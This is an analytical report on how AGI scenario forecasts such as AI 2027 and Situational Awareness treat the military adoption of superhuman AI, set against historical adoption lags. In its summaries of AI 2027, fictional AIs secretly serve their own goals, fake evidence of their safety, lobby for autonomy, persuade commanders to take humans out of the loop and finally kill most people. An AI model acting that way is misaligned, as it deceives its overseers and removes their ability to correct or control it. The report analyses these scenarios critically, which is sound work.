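# How AGI Scenario Forecasts Treat the Military Adoption of Superhuman AI

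## What it takes for armed forces to absorb a new technology

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how AI development might go, written to be as concrete as a prediction. The best-known examples describe the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans at essentially every cognitive task, and then of superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at those tasks. In these stories, superhuman AI changes the military balance within months or a few years of its invention. Armed forces have usually needed far longer to take up a new technology, because they have to pay for it, test it, train people on it and reorganize around it. Any scenario should therefore explain what would have to happen, once superhuman AI existed, before an army fought differently.

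Two scenarios have shaped the discussion. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and extends the argument to international rivalry and a government AI project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI overtaking all humans at all tasks during 2027 and offers two endings. In the race ending, the leading American company continues development even though its AI shows signs of pursuing its own goals. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design.

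The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". Eli Lifland, one of the team, qualified this in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that many of the details were individually unlikely. On the largest points, which Lifland said included government involvement, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. It therefore seems fair to count a wrong pace for government adoption as a whole against the forecast, while giving little weight to a wrong date for one contract.

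### From a working model to a changed army

Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and an armed force fighting differently because of it. During that time, in roughly this order, the force secures funding, signs a contract, tests the technology and gets security approval for it, connects it to networks and data, trains people to use it, revises doctrine, reorganises, and changes who makes decisions.

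To acquire a new technology, armed forces first need a contract and funding that lasts more than a year. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) argues that Congress should set up a multi-year fund for AI infrastructure, because projects otherwise stall when leaders rotate and priorities shift. Plummer is a former senior official of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025).

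Testers then have to check whether the system works when an enemy tries to fool it, and security officials have to decide which secrets it may handle. Plummer recalls a trial in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon and its sensors missed them. He would keep every AI system out of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, until an independent team had tried to make it fail. Models have improved since he wrote this in December 2025, and a better model will pass more of the tests, but testers still have to run them.

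Connecting AI models to military networks and data is duller work and may be slower. Plummer says the vast majority of the Pentagon's information technology consists of 1970s-era mainframes and the services' separate networks, which cannot safely host advanced models. The military may also lack the right data. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes that a chatbot trained on the internet will not help anyone spot a Russian missile launch sooner. That task needs specialised data, much of which has to come from simulation because nobody has fought a nuclear war with such missiles.

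The amount of training matters, because a little can do harm. Horowitz describes research with Lauren Kahn on automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its record justifies. People who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and only those who knew more came close to the right level of trust. A force may therefore be most prone to accidents when it is halfway through its training.

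Doctrine is the official account of how a force fights, and training and organisation follow from it. Reorganising means creating new units, specialities and routes to promotion. Armed forces have sometimes reorganised too early. In the 1950s the US Army replaced its regimental system with battle groups designed for a war with tactical nuclear weapons. These proved too small for prolonged combat, and Plummer reckons that the experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready in the meantime. In the early 2000s the Army planned automated and unmanned formations under Future Combat Systems, a programme that cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled.

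*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026) also describes weapons that officials had praised as revolutionary. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun and cancelled it in 2021. A former Air Force secretary had suggested that the Airborne Laser, an anti-missile weapon carried on a Boeing 747, might rank with the atomic bomb; the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. In both cases the technology failed, whereas a scenario assumes that its technology works. Even so, officers who have heard such promises before have good reason to wait for proof, which delays adoption.

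The last step concerns command and control, meaning the people, rules and networks through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of electricity in warfare, reports that the US Navy could have used radio as early as 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radio meant that a captain could take orders from shore, and AI could change command further. Horowitz contrasts an autonomous aircraft flying a mission that people have assigned with a regional commander who lets an algorithm choose the targets and match them to weapons. The second case hands over operational authority, the power to decide or order military action rather than advise on it.

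### Four stages for dating adoption

These steps overlap in real programmes, so a single "date of adoption" is ambiguous. To make the cases below comparable, this report dates each one by four stages. The table illustrates them with American carrier aviation, based on the history in Jones (2026), *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*. The matching of events to stages is an interpretation of that history.

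| Stage | What has to be true | US carrier aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff can use the technology | By 1929, when the carrier *Saratoga* made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal |
| Operational use | A unit relies on it in real operations | Early 1942, with raids on the Marshall and Gilbert Islands |
| Institutional footing | A budget line, doctrine and training exist | Mid-1943, when the Pacific Fleet issued common doctrine |
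| Force-wide integration | Most relevant units are organised around it | Early 1944, with the multi-carrier Task Force 58 |

The whole process took about fifteen years, some thirteen of them before the first combat use. The Navy had enough equipment and evidence during that time. It had seven carriers before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and in a 1932 exercise the *Lexington* had carried out a simulated air raid on that base. But official evaluators focused on the operational shortcomings, and as late as 1939 Admiral Ernest King was warning against using carriers for sustained strikes. Then the Japanese destroyed much of the battleship fleet that the doctrine depended on, and the remaining stages took about two years, with heavy losses.

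The stages also overlap. The Navy had funded carriers and trained pilots well before it had a workable doctrine for them, which is why institutional footing requires doctrine as well as funding and training. Access is the easiest stage to announce, and in this case it came long before the Navy changed how it planned to fight.

### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael C. Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which explains the spread of a military innovation by what it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The higher either requirement, the more slowly the innovation spreads and the fewer states attempt it. A state that attempts it succeeds only if its money and capacity for change exceed what the innovation requires.

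Cost is mostly the price per unit, and it falls when civilians buy the same technology. Capacity for change is harder to measure. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from three indicators: how broadly a force defines its main task, how much of its budget goes to experiments, and how old the organisation is, counted from the last regime change or the last major war it lost. Older organisations should be more rigid.

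Horowitz chose cases that differ in financial cost and in how much organisational change they require. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganisation, since even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. Suicide bombing is cheap but organisationally hard. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book, recounts how established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Battleships are in the middle on both measures.

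Carrier warfare scores high on both. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recounts that Britain invented the carrier in 1918 and used its aircraft as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used the ship as a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China had worked on carrier operations for two decades by 2018 and was only starting to become competent. The American and British navies did differ, but Jones's chronology suggests Horowitz makes the American conversion sound easier than it was.

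The Yale reviewer raises two objections that bear on AI forecasts. The first is that the theory risks being circular. If nobody can measure capacity for change independently, analysts may infer it from a state's success, and then the theory explains nothing. The three indicators are meant to prevent this, but the reviewer finds them either vague or too narrow, and that criticism seems right. The second objection is that the theory leaves out demand. North Korea is poor but built nuclear weapons because it badly wanted them. Horowitz replies that fear can explain which states try but not which succeed. This reply matters in a scenario where two great powers believe they are in a race, because demand is then as high as it could be. If the theory is right, panic will produce money and contracts faster than it produces competent units.

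The 2018 article applies the theory only to narrow AI systems, which are built for particular tasks. Training a model needs expensive hardware, but the finished software is cheap to copy and run, so cost may not hold adoption back for long. How much an army must reorganise depends on what it uses AI for. Horowitz expected the Pentagon to adopt Project Maven, which uses algorithms to analyse drone video, with little difficulty because it threatened no high-status occupation. Systems that help to run a battle would need new specialities and a different path to promotion. Under the theory, an army should therefore adopt AI for analysis well before it does so for command. More recently, in the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz estimated that AI could be in every military system a decade from now.

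### General-purpose technologies and the electrical precedent

Ding and Dafoe think comparisons with carriers and nuclear weapons mislead because AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses nearly everywhere, and delivers its full benefit only when other technologies and working practices change to suit it. Electricity is the standard example. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until their owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the plant. As a result, the dynamo of 1871 did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

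They argue that armed forces followed the same pattern, changing broadly and late. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet carried wireless telegraphs in 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Part of the delay came from the need for specialist personnel. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the United States formed one eight years later, during the war with Spain.

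Ding and Dafoe use the submarine as a contrast because it was a narrower invention that the same navies encountered in the same period. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Russia kept close to Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications. At Tannenberg, early in the First World War, one of Russia's two main armies had twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a wide civilian base of skills and suppliers. They doubt that commercially driven AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and China, which Horowitz had considered possible.

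If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, its full military effect would arrive around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this as an analogy from a single case, and acknowledge in a footnote that adoption in general may be speeding up.

Their dates are better evidence that the change is broad than that it is slow. Radio took fourteen years to go from its first fitting in the British fleet to wide use there, and the submarine took thirteen years from its first modern example. Radio looks much slower in their dates partly because they count from Hertz's laboratory work and partly because some services adopted it so late. American carriers took about fifteen years by the table above, although counting from the British invention of 1918 would make it twenty-six. In this small and hand-picked set of cases, one military use of a new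 technology takes something like a decade and a half, and a general-purpose technology goes on producing new uses for decades after that. A scenario does not need all of those uses, so if a handful would be enough to upset the military balance, the right comparison is the lag for a single use rather than the 2050s.

### A technology that can help with its own adoption

All of this evidence comes from technologies that could not do any of the work of adoption, such as redesigning a factory around the dynamo or writing a signals manual for the radio. AI can already do work of this kind, which is the strongest reason to think that the historical record may be a poor guide. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, because skilled human thought is now the scarcest input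 at every step from the first idea to the finished weapon.

Lavelle expects some things to speed up more than others. Laboratories would still have to make and measure new materials, test ranges would have to try out prototypes, and factories would have to retool. A unit without a fast data link would gain nothing directly from an AI in a distant data centre, and without reports from the field the AI would be working on outdated problems. Spending money in advance can ease these physical limits. Lavelle's bottlenecks do not include doctrine, promotion or the question of who gives the orders, although that last question took up most of the US Navy's fifteen years with radio.

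## AI 2027: military integration month by month

*AI 2027* relies heavily on the idea that AI could help with its own adoption, but never argues for that idea in a military context. It mentions the armed forces in passing, in a story about OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American race to superintelligence, and some of the most useful details are in footnotes. Put in date order, these passages give a fairly full account of how the Pentagon buys the AI but very little detail on how it learns to fight with it.

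### Late 2026 to October 2027

The first military event in AI 2027 comes in late 2026, when the Pentagon is paying OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, but "integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". According to a footnote, the two sides use an other transaction authority (OTA) agreement, which avoids most ordinary procurement rules. The contract also has a DX rating, which puts it ahead of lower-priority orders. AI 2027 is "not at all confident" that the Pentagon would choose this route and picked one to be concrete. Since the route is a fast one, the scenario evidently expects integration to be slow even with a quick contract.

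In the July 2025 PDF of *AI 2027*, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain in late 2026. In the website version, as it stood in August 2026, the Pentagon is "quietly but significantly" scaling up its contracting, which implies earlier contracts, though the website doesn't date them. Both versions describe integration as slow.

People who have scored the forecast like this passage. In a 2026 retrospective, the forecasting company FutureSearch listed it first among the parallels with real events, quoting the website's wording. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, a scorecard of 53 predictions posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies are developing about a year ahead of the story. That is good evidence about access, the first of the four stages. But a contract can come early without any unit relying on the model, so neither score settles whether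 integration was slow.

In January 2027 OpenBrain restricts knowledge of its new model, Agent-2, to about 250 people, ten of whom work at the Pentagon. A month later it presents Agent-2 to the Pentagon and other agencies. Defence officials see a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, because thousands of copies could look for weaknesses at once, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Then Chinese spies steal the model. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, but they do little damage. Military and intelligence staff also join OpenBrain's security team. AI 2027 does not specify whether Agent-2 took part in the attacks, and the only military staff it describes at OpenBrain are there to guard the AI.

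In May the contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to hold a security clearance within two months, and most employees get one in time. This is one of the few bureaucratic steps for which AI 2027 gives a duration. The requirement applies to the company's staff, and AI 2027 does not discuss the separate process of approving the model itself for secret networks.

AI 2027 has AI speeding up OpenBrain's research about 25 times by August 2027. The President is uneasy about whether it is completely safe to integrate these systems into military command-and-control networks. OpenBrain assures him that they have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient. A footnote adds that nobody has yet integrated the latest models in this way, but officials have tried older ones for data analysis and surveillance and have "many exciting plans." It seems believable that the military would still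 be testing older models in supporting roles eight to ten months after the contract.

In October a leaked memo reveals evidence that Agent-4, the newest model, is working against the company. The government amends the 2026 contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and executives, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits at this decision. In a summary of its scenario, AI Futures Project adds that senior Pentagon officials share in the decision and would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

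### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's interests. By November Agent-5 is arguing for more autonomy, saying it could help with defence research, attack China through computer networks without leaving a trace, and lobby the government "to smooth OpenBrain's path through the bureaucracy". OpenBrain agrees to all of this. AI 2027 had not mentioned the bureaucracy since it was holding up integration a year earlier, and now treats it as a problem that a good enough lobbyist can fix.

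*AI 2027* dates superintelligence to December 2027. In the same month, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and separate clusters of copies on secure sites handle classified material. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours a day. Others in the armed forces can choose from a range of smaller AI products that Agent-5 has designed. The scenario has no lag between superintelligence and its military use. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the general still makes the decision and an adviser on a screen needs only a secure computer and a general willing to consult it, not a connection to radars, ships or the antiquated networks that Plummer describes.

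The decisive passage is a few sentences set in mid-2028. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build new drones, missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can resist them. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Senior American commanders then set aside "their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop" and speed up the deployment of Agent-5 across the armed forces and the arms industry. A long footnote suggests weapons and functions, including command and control. Speeding up deployment implies that it had already begun, but AI 2027 does not describe how it began or any unit that took part.

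AI 2027 also does not explain which loop it means. Letting a machine fire an interceptor without human approval is a much smaller step than letting it run a campaign. In the same entry, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Humans therefore seem to keep formal authority over high-level decisions while giving up an unspecified amount of it over lower-level ones. That is too vague to check against events, although the forecast is otherwise very specific.

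AI Futures Project's summary gives the government's motives. The AI performs superbly on tests, China is close behind, and officials want better and more efficient decisions. Convincing them is "not very difficult", because they wanted to do it anyway. An appendix adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the decision easier to believe, but it doesn't address implementation, which takes the armed forces years even after lobbyists get a military programme approved.

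Both countries set up special economic zones to build the weapons. In these zones the government waives red tape, AI acts as central planner, and Agent-5 directs the workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories and some goes into weapons. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. New medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, at a record speed that AI 2027 still calls "excruciatingly slow". The scenario therefore accepts that a cautious agency can slow down even a superintelligence, but it never mentions the Pentagon's testers, who do a similar job.

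By 2029 both countries are "bristling with new weapons", including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insects, and new missiles and interceptors. The two governments then agree to end the buildup and replace their AIs with a shared successor, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve themselves. The successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Because the two countries never use their new arsenals against each other, AI 2027 does not have to address whether forces assembled so quickly would have worked against a capable enemy.

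### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and builds a new series of models, starting with Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. The slowdown applies to AI research, but the military buildup that follows is, if anything, faster.

In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to move most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain. By December the United States and China are trying to sabotage each other's AI projects and have reached a deadlock in cyberwarfare, though American attacks and the fear of them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't.

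Safer-3 arrives in February 2028 and beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The American side can now use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan and carry out attacks on China's main AI site, and these attacks slow Chinese progress by 40 percent. They require no new vehicles and few new soldiers. This is the clearest case of operational use in either ending, because the agents take part in an actual conflict. AI 2027 does not specify whether the military, an intelligence agency or OpenBrain runs them.

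The President asks Safer-3 for strategic advice and gets three options. The United States could hold its AI back, in which case China might deploy its own aggressively in its military and economy and gain an overwhelming advantage. It could race, deploying superintelligence until it can defeat China by force or from within, at the risk of provoking a war, perhaps a nuclear one. Or it could make a deal. The President chooses to race, expecting that a deal will still be possible if war breaks out. In all three options, leaders choose how fast to deploy the AI. Safer-3 does not mention that an army might want the AI badly and still be unable to integrate it quickly.

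Manufacturing is the one constraint that AI 2027 takes seriously, calling the bottleneck "physical". The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario projects that output will reach a million a month by the middle of 2028, and concedes that this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. An appendix models the conversion on the American switch to war production in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent management would make it about five times faster, with the caveat that this is very uncertain. This estimate of factory conversion is the most careful one the scenario gives for any step in adoption.

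Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending, appears in April 2028. In May the President announces superhuman AI to the public. The special economic zones are already producing robots, and the Pentagon "gets first priority". Most of the robots work in factories and on construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. This robot army is much smaller than the human armies but much more advanced. The arms race pushes both sides to trust their AIs more. AI 2027 does not show any commander in this ending deciding to take humans out of the loop. A later appendix mentions AIs deployed throughout "government, industry, and the military", so the integration must have happened, but AI 2027 doesn't give a date for it.

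In June, American diplomats attend a summit while Safer-4 advises some of them through earpieces. In July, the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty under which both sides will replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. The replacement takes several months, and in October the new chips are still a minority. Oddly, AI 2027 allows more time for swapping chips than for forming an army. The arms buildup slows over the summer, and the Vice President wins the November election. Around 2030, in the last use of force, the AIs use drones to help turn pro-democracy protests in China into a bloodless coup. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a world government under American control.

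### The intervals

The table below counts "late 2026" as October to December and "mid-2028" as June or July. The website's wording implies earlier contracts, which would make the intervals that start with the first contract minimums.

| Interval | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence to military deployment | About 6 months (December 2027 to mid-2028) | About 1 month (April to May 2028, when factories are building robots for war) |
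| Deployment to new weapons | 6 to 15 months (mid-2028 to some point in 2029) | None, since the weapons are the first deployment the authors describe |
| First contract to humans out of the loop | 18 to 21 months | No date |
| First contract to new weapons | 2 to 3 years | 17 to 19 months |

Surprisingly, the slowdown ending produces its weapons sooner than the race ending. *AI 2027* gives no reason why a more cautious America would arm faster. It dates the slowdown ending month by month but most of the race ending's last three years only by year, so the gap may be partly an artifact of the dating. Factories in the race ending also make some weapons during 2028, before the entry that describes the new arsenals.

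The six months between superintelligence and military deployment matter most. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that Agent-5 runs at about 200 times human speed, so its copies get through a century of work in the half year that officers have before they are supposed to rely on it. According to another footnote, even Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. By comparison, the US Navy took about two years to switch to carriers during wartime.

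*AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and says AI progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress by early 2026 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure covers only AI progress, and an army could still take six months or ten years to adopt the AI once it arrives.

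### What the authors show and what they assume

The next table sets the story against the steps of adoption described earlier, with the making of weapons added at the end.

| Step | In the story | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and contract | An OTA agreement in late 2026, with new terms up to October 2027; private investors put trillions into the 2028 factories | Shown, though Congress never votes on military funding |
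| Testing and security approval | Clearances for staff, secure clusters, excellent results on unspecified tests | Partly shown; Agent-5 also fakes evidence of its own safety |
| Networks and data | Trials of older models by August 2027 | Assumed for the newest models |
| Training of troops | Nothing | Assumed |
| Doctrine | Nothing | Assumed |
| Reorganisation | A robot army exists by May 2028 in the slowdown ending | Assumed |
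| Authority to decide | Commanders accept its transfer in mid-2028 in the race ending | Shown in a sentence; the AI achieves it through persuasion |
| Design and production of weapons | New designs, converted factories, supervised workers | The AI does it through planning and factory management |

In AI 2027, the Pentagon reaches the first of the four stages, access, in late 2026. In the slowdown ending, American cyber agents reach operational use by February 2028, and force-wide integration seems to follow within months. Neither ending includes the remaining stage, institutional footing, which the history of aircraft carriers suggests is hard to skip.

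Some of these gaps are a matter of focus. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Lawfare that the story becomes a history of the whole world because AI grows so important that everything else "gets steamrolled by it". Readers cannot expect a story that broad to cover staff colleges in detail. But if AI overcomes the lag, AI 2027 should explain how, and it does so only for factories and persuasion.

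AI 2027 has a better answer available, which is that the AI might not need the old army. In an appendix on how someone could seize power, it describes hypothetical armies of drones and robots designed and piloted by the AIs in OpenBrain's datacentres. Once such an army was stronger than the human one, military power would depend on who controlled the AIs. The old army would be replaced rather than having to adopt AI, so nobody would have to retrain the infantry or change how it promotes officers. This fits the slowdown ending quite well, but it fits the race ending less well because commanders there deploy Agent-5 into their existing forces.

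Replacement would not remove every delay either. According to another footnote, the new robots are smarter than humans only while they are connected to large AIs in datacentres; otherwise they rely on smaller onboard models that can manage most simple jobs. An enemy would try to cut that link at once, so someone would have to build and test military networks that could survive attack. A robot army would also need rules about whom it may attack and an agreed chain of command. A superintelligence could draft those rules in an afternoon, but officers might not trust them that quickly. AI 2027 deals with this by having Agent-5 persuade the officers.

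*AI 2027* acknowledges the adoption lag in 2026 but has it disappear in 2028. It attributes the lag to bureaucracy and procurement. Agent-5 promises to overcome the bureaucracy by lobbying, and the special economic zones waive the rules for factories and laboratories. The scenario doesn't list training or doctrine as obstacles, so it never explains how the military overcomes them. The race ending jumps from December 2027, when generals can ask Agent-5 for advice, to mid-2028, when commanders accept taking humans out of the loop, and so skips the six months in which almost all of the military adoption of superintelligence happens.

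## How Situational Awareness and other scenarios treat military adoption

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027 appeared. Both expect superintelligence to overturn the military balance. In AI 2027 an AI persuades commanders to rely on it, whereas Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that existing armed forces would stop mattering. He allows a few years for this, compared with a few months in AI 2027, but says little about what the armed forces would do during that time.

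### From automated research to new weapons

The sequence starts inside the AI companies. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in the series, Aschenbrenner writes that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. A company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He allows another year or two in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate. That delay would put the big acceleration in 2028 and superintelligence at the end of the decade.

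The AIs then move on to other fields. They solve robotics, which Aschenbrenner regards mainly as a software problem, and factories go from human workers directed by AI to robots alone. Robots might slow progress, since engineers have to test them in the real world and build the first ones by ordinary means, but he doubts the delay would exceed a few years. Weapons research accelerates too. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on military power, imagines the military inventions of the twentieth century arriving in less than a decade, with a couple of years between trench warfare and tank armies and a couple more before supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles.

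Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years.

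The war is good evidence of how much a technological lead helps once the weapons are in the field. But the coalition's guided munitions, night sights and stealth aircraft were already in units that had trained with them, so the war doesn't show how long it takes to reach that point. A country that reaches superintelligence two years early still has to build its new weapons and teach people to use them. If its rival needs just as long for that, the leader stays two years ahead but gets its advantage later, while a rival that can do it two years faster eliminates the lead.

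Aschenbrenner addresses this kind of problem in one sentence. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions that could slow things down", but replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. His reply addresses doubts about the science, since fairly modest improvements were enough in the 1991 Gulf War, but not the frictions, because an army has to buy and learn to use modest weapons too.

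Aschenbrenner takes bottlenecks much more seriously when he writes about AI research than when he writes about military adoption. He considers at length whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the automated researchers down. He also discusses a lesson from economics that when a company automates 70 percent of a job, the remaining 30 percent soon limits how fast the job gets done. That lesson seems to apply clearly to an army. If an AI can design a missile in a day, the speed of deployment depends on testing, manufacturing and crew training. Aschenbrenner comes closest to this point in a remark about economic growth, where he expects regulation to protect some human lawyers and doctors, and adds that competition might force governments to remove such barriers for military production. Removing them would help the factories, but it wouldn't help the units waiting to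 use what the factories make.

### Winning before deployment

*Situational Awareness* also describes a faster route, which better answers the objection that adoption would take too long. If AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive. The first superintelligences might provide a decisive advantage "even before being broadly deployed". His examples are hacking that shuts down an opponent's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten to kill its leaders, and new biological weapons.

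Of these, only hacking avoids deployment. Drones need a factory and someone to get them within range. A biological weapon needs a laboratory, and a rational attacker would also want a way to protect its own side. Hacking needs a data centre, a few operators and a way into the target's networks. A small unit could start using an AI for this in real operations while the rest of the force carried on as before, much as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. If the attacks could stop an opponent from fighting at all, the adoption lag would hardly matter. The essay asserts that this is possible but doesn't examine how much of a modern force would keep working with its networks down, or whether the defender could use its own, slightly weaker AI to fix the vulnerabilities first.

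Aschenbrenner goes further and thinks superintelligence would probably allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. In his account, better sensors would find the submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip in to sabotage the missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile the rival still launched. This again depends on mass production, and it would be very hard to test because no government can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's submarines. A single missed submarine could destroy several cities, so a president would want evidence that simulations can't fully provide, no matter how capable the AI running them is.

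In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that there would be a gap between having superintelligence and having the weapons to go with it. He writes that rivals would have a big incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader gained a physical advantage such as missile defence or drone swarms. Slow adoption therefore looks dangerous as well as inconvenient, because rivals have a reason to strike first until the leader fields its weapons.

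### The Project

Aschenbrenner's main institutional prediction is that the US government will take charge of AGI. His essay *The Project* dates some form of government effort to 2027 or 2028, a rapid acceleration of AI research to 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to 2030. The leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He suggests that the project could be a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it need not involve nationalisation.

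Such a project would remove much of the gap between the laboratory and the military. In AI 2027 the Pentagon starts as an outside customer, whereas under The Project the government would already be paying for the model, vetting its developers and guarding the data centres before superintelligence existed. Weapons designers could plan for a new model while it was still in training. Aschenbrenner wants the government to step in a couple of years early so that it has time to tighten security, build a working merged laboratory and brief key officials.

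The gap between the project and the fighting units would remain. Boeing and Lockheed Martin have worked closely with the Pentagon for decades, and their aircraft still go through its budgets, tests and training. Aschenbrenner lists the tasks of the project's future head and gives "rapidly remaking US forces" one clause, after building AGI, catching spies and using superintelligence to develop new technology. That person would have no power to close an infantry school or retire an aircraft carrier. Even a very competent project could finish its work and then have to wait for the armed services to adopt the results.

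Aschenbrenner expects that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and need replacing. But an arsenal becomes obsolete only when somebody can use weapons that beat it. His date therefore assumes that at least one country will have fielded such weapons within about three or four years of superintelligence. That allows more time than AI 2027 does, but it is still much faster than the US Navy's adoption of carriers.

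*Situational Awareness* cites the Covid pandemic as evidence that Washington can move quickly. Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP only weeks after the government had seemed oblivious to the threat. The paper also describes the slow start of the atomic bomb project. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, officials formed a committee and gave Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Both examples concern money and political decisions, so they make it easier to believe that Congress would fund The Project in a panic, but not that competent military units would follow as quickly.

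Aschenbrenner's discussion of command is mostly about who should be at the top. He wants elected governments, not chief executives, to control superintelligence because it would be the most powerful weapon in existence. Lower in the chain of command, he expects people to give up control to AI. In *Superalignment*, an essay that draws on his work at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, he predicts that armed forces will integrate these systems "within a small number of years", because those that refused would face complete dominance by their adversaries. He thinks promises to keep a human in the loop will be broken, as were earlier promises not to connect AI to the internet.

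Situational Awareness explains that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superhuman AI will follow even basic rules, such as not lying. Aschenbrenner is optimistic that researchers can solve this, but he doesn't expect armed forces to wait until they do. One of his examples of failure is a drone swarm that oversteps its rules of engagement. His comparison with connecting AI to the internet seems weak. A company can connect a chatbot with a software update and bears little of the risk, but an officer who lets an AI choose targets may have to answer for the result. Many officers would have to make that choice before a whole army worked this way. Competition gives governments a strong motive to push them, but it's unclear how long that would take.

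### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project followed its forecast *AI 2027* with a plan, *AI 2040*, which it also calls Plan A. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, but the plan does include one forecast, that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the two governments act decisively.

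In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), fear of military use makes a deal between the United States and China necessary. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that American leaders in the late 2020s feel they are losing control of AI, but analysts tell them that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous strategic advantage. China has similar worries and is behind, so it benefits from an enforced tie. The two countries take joint control of the AI chip supply, track down existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect.

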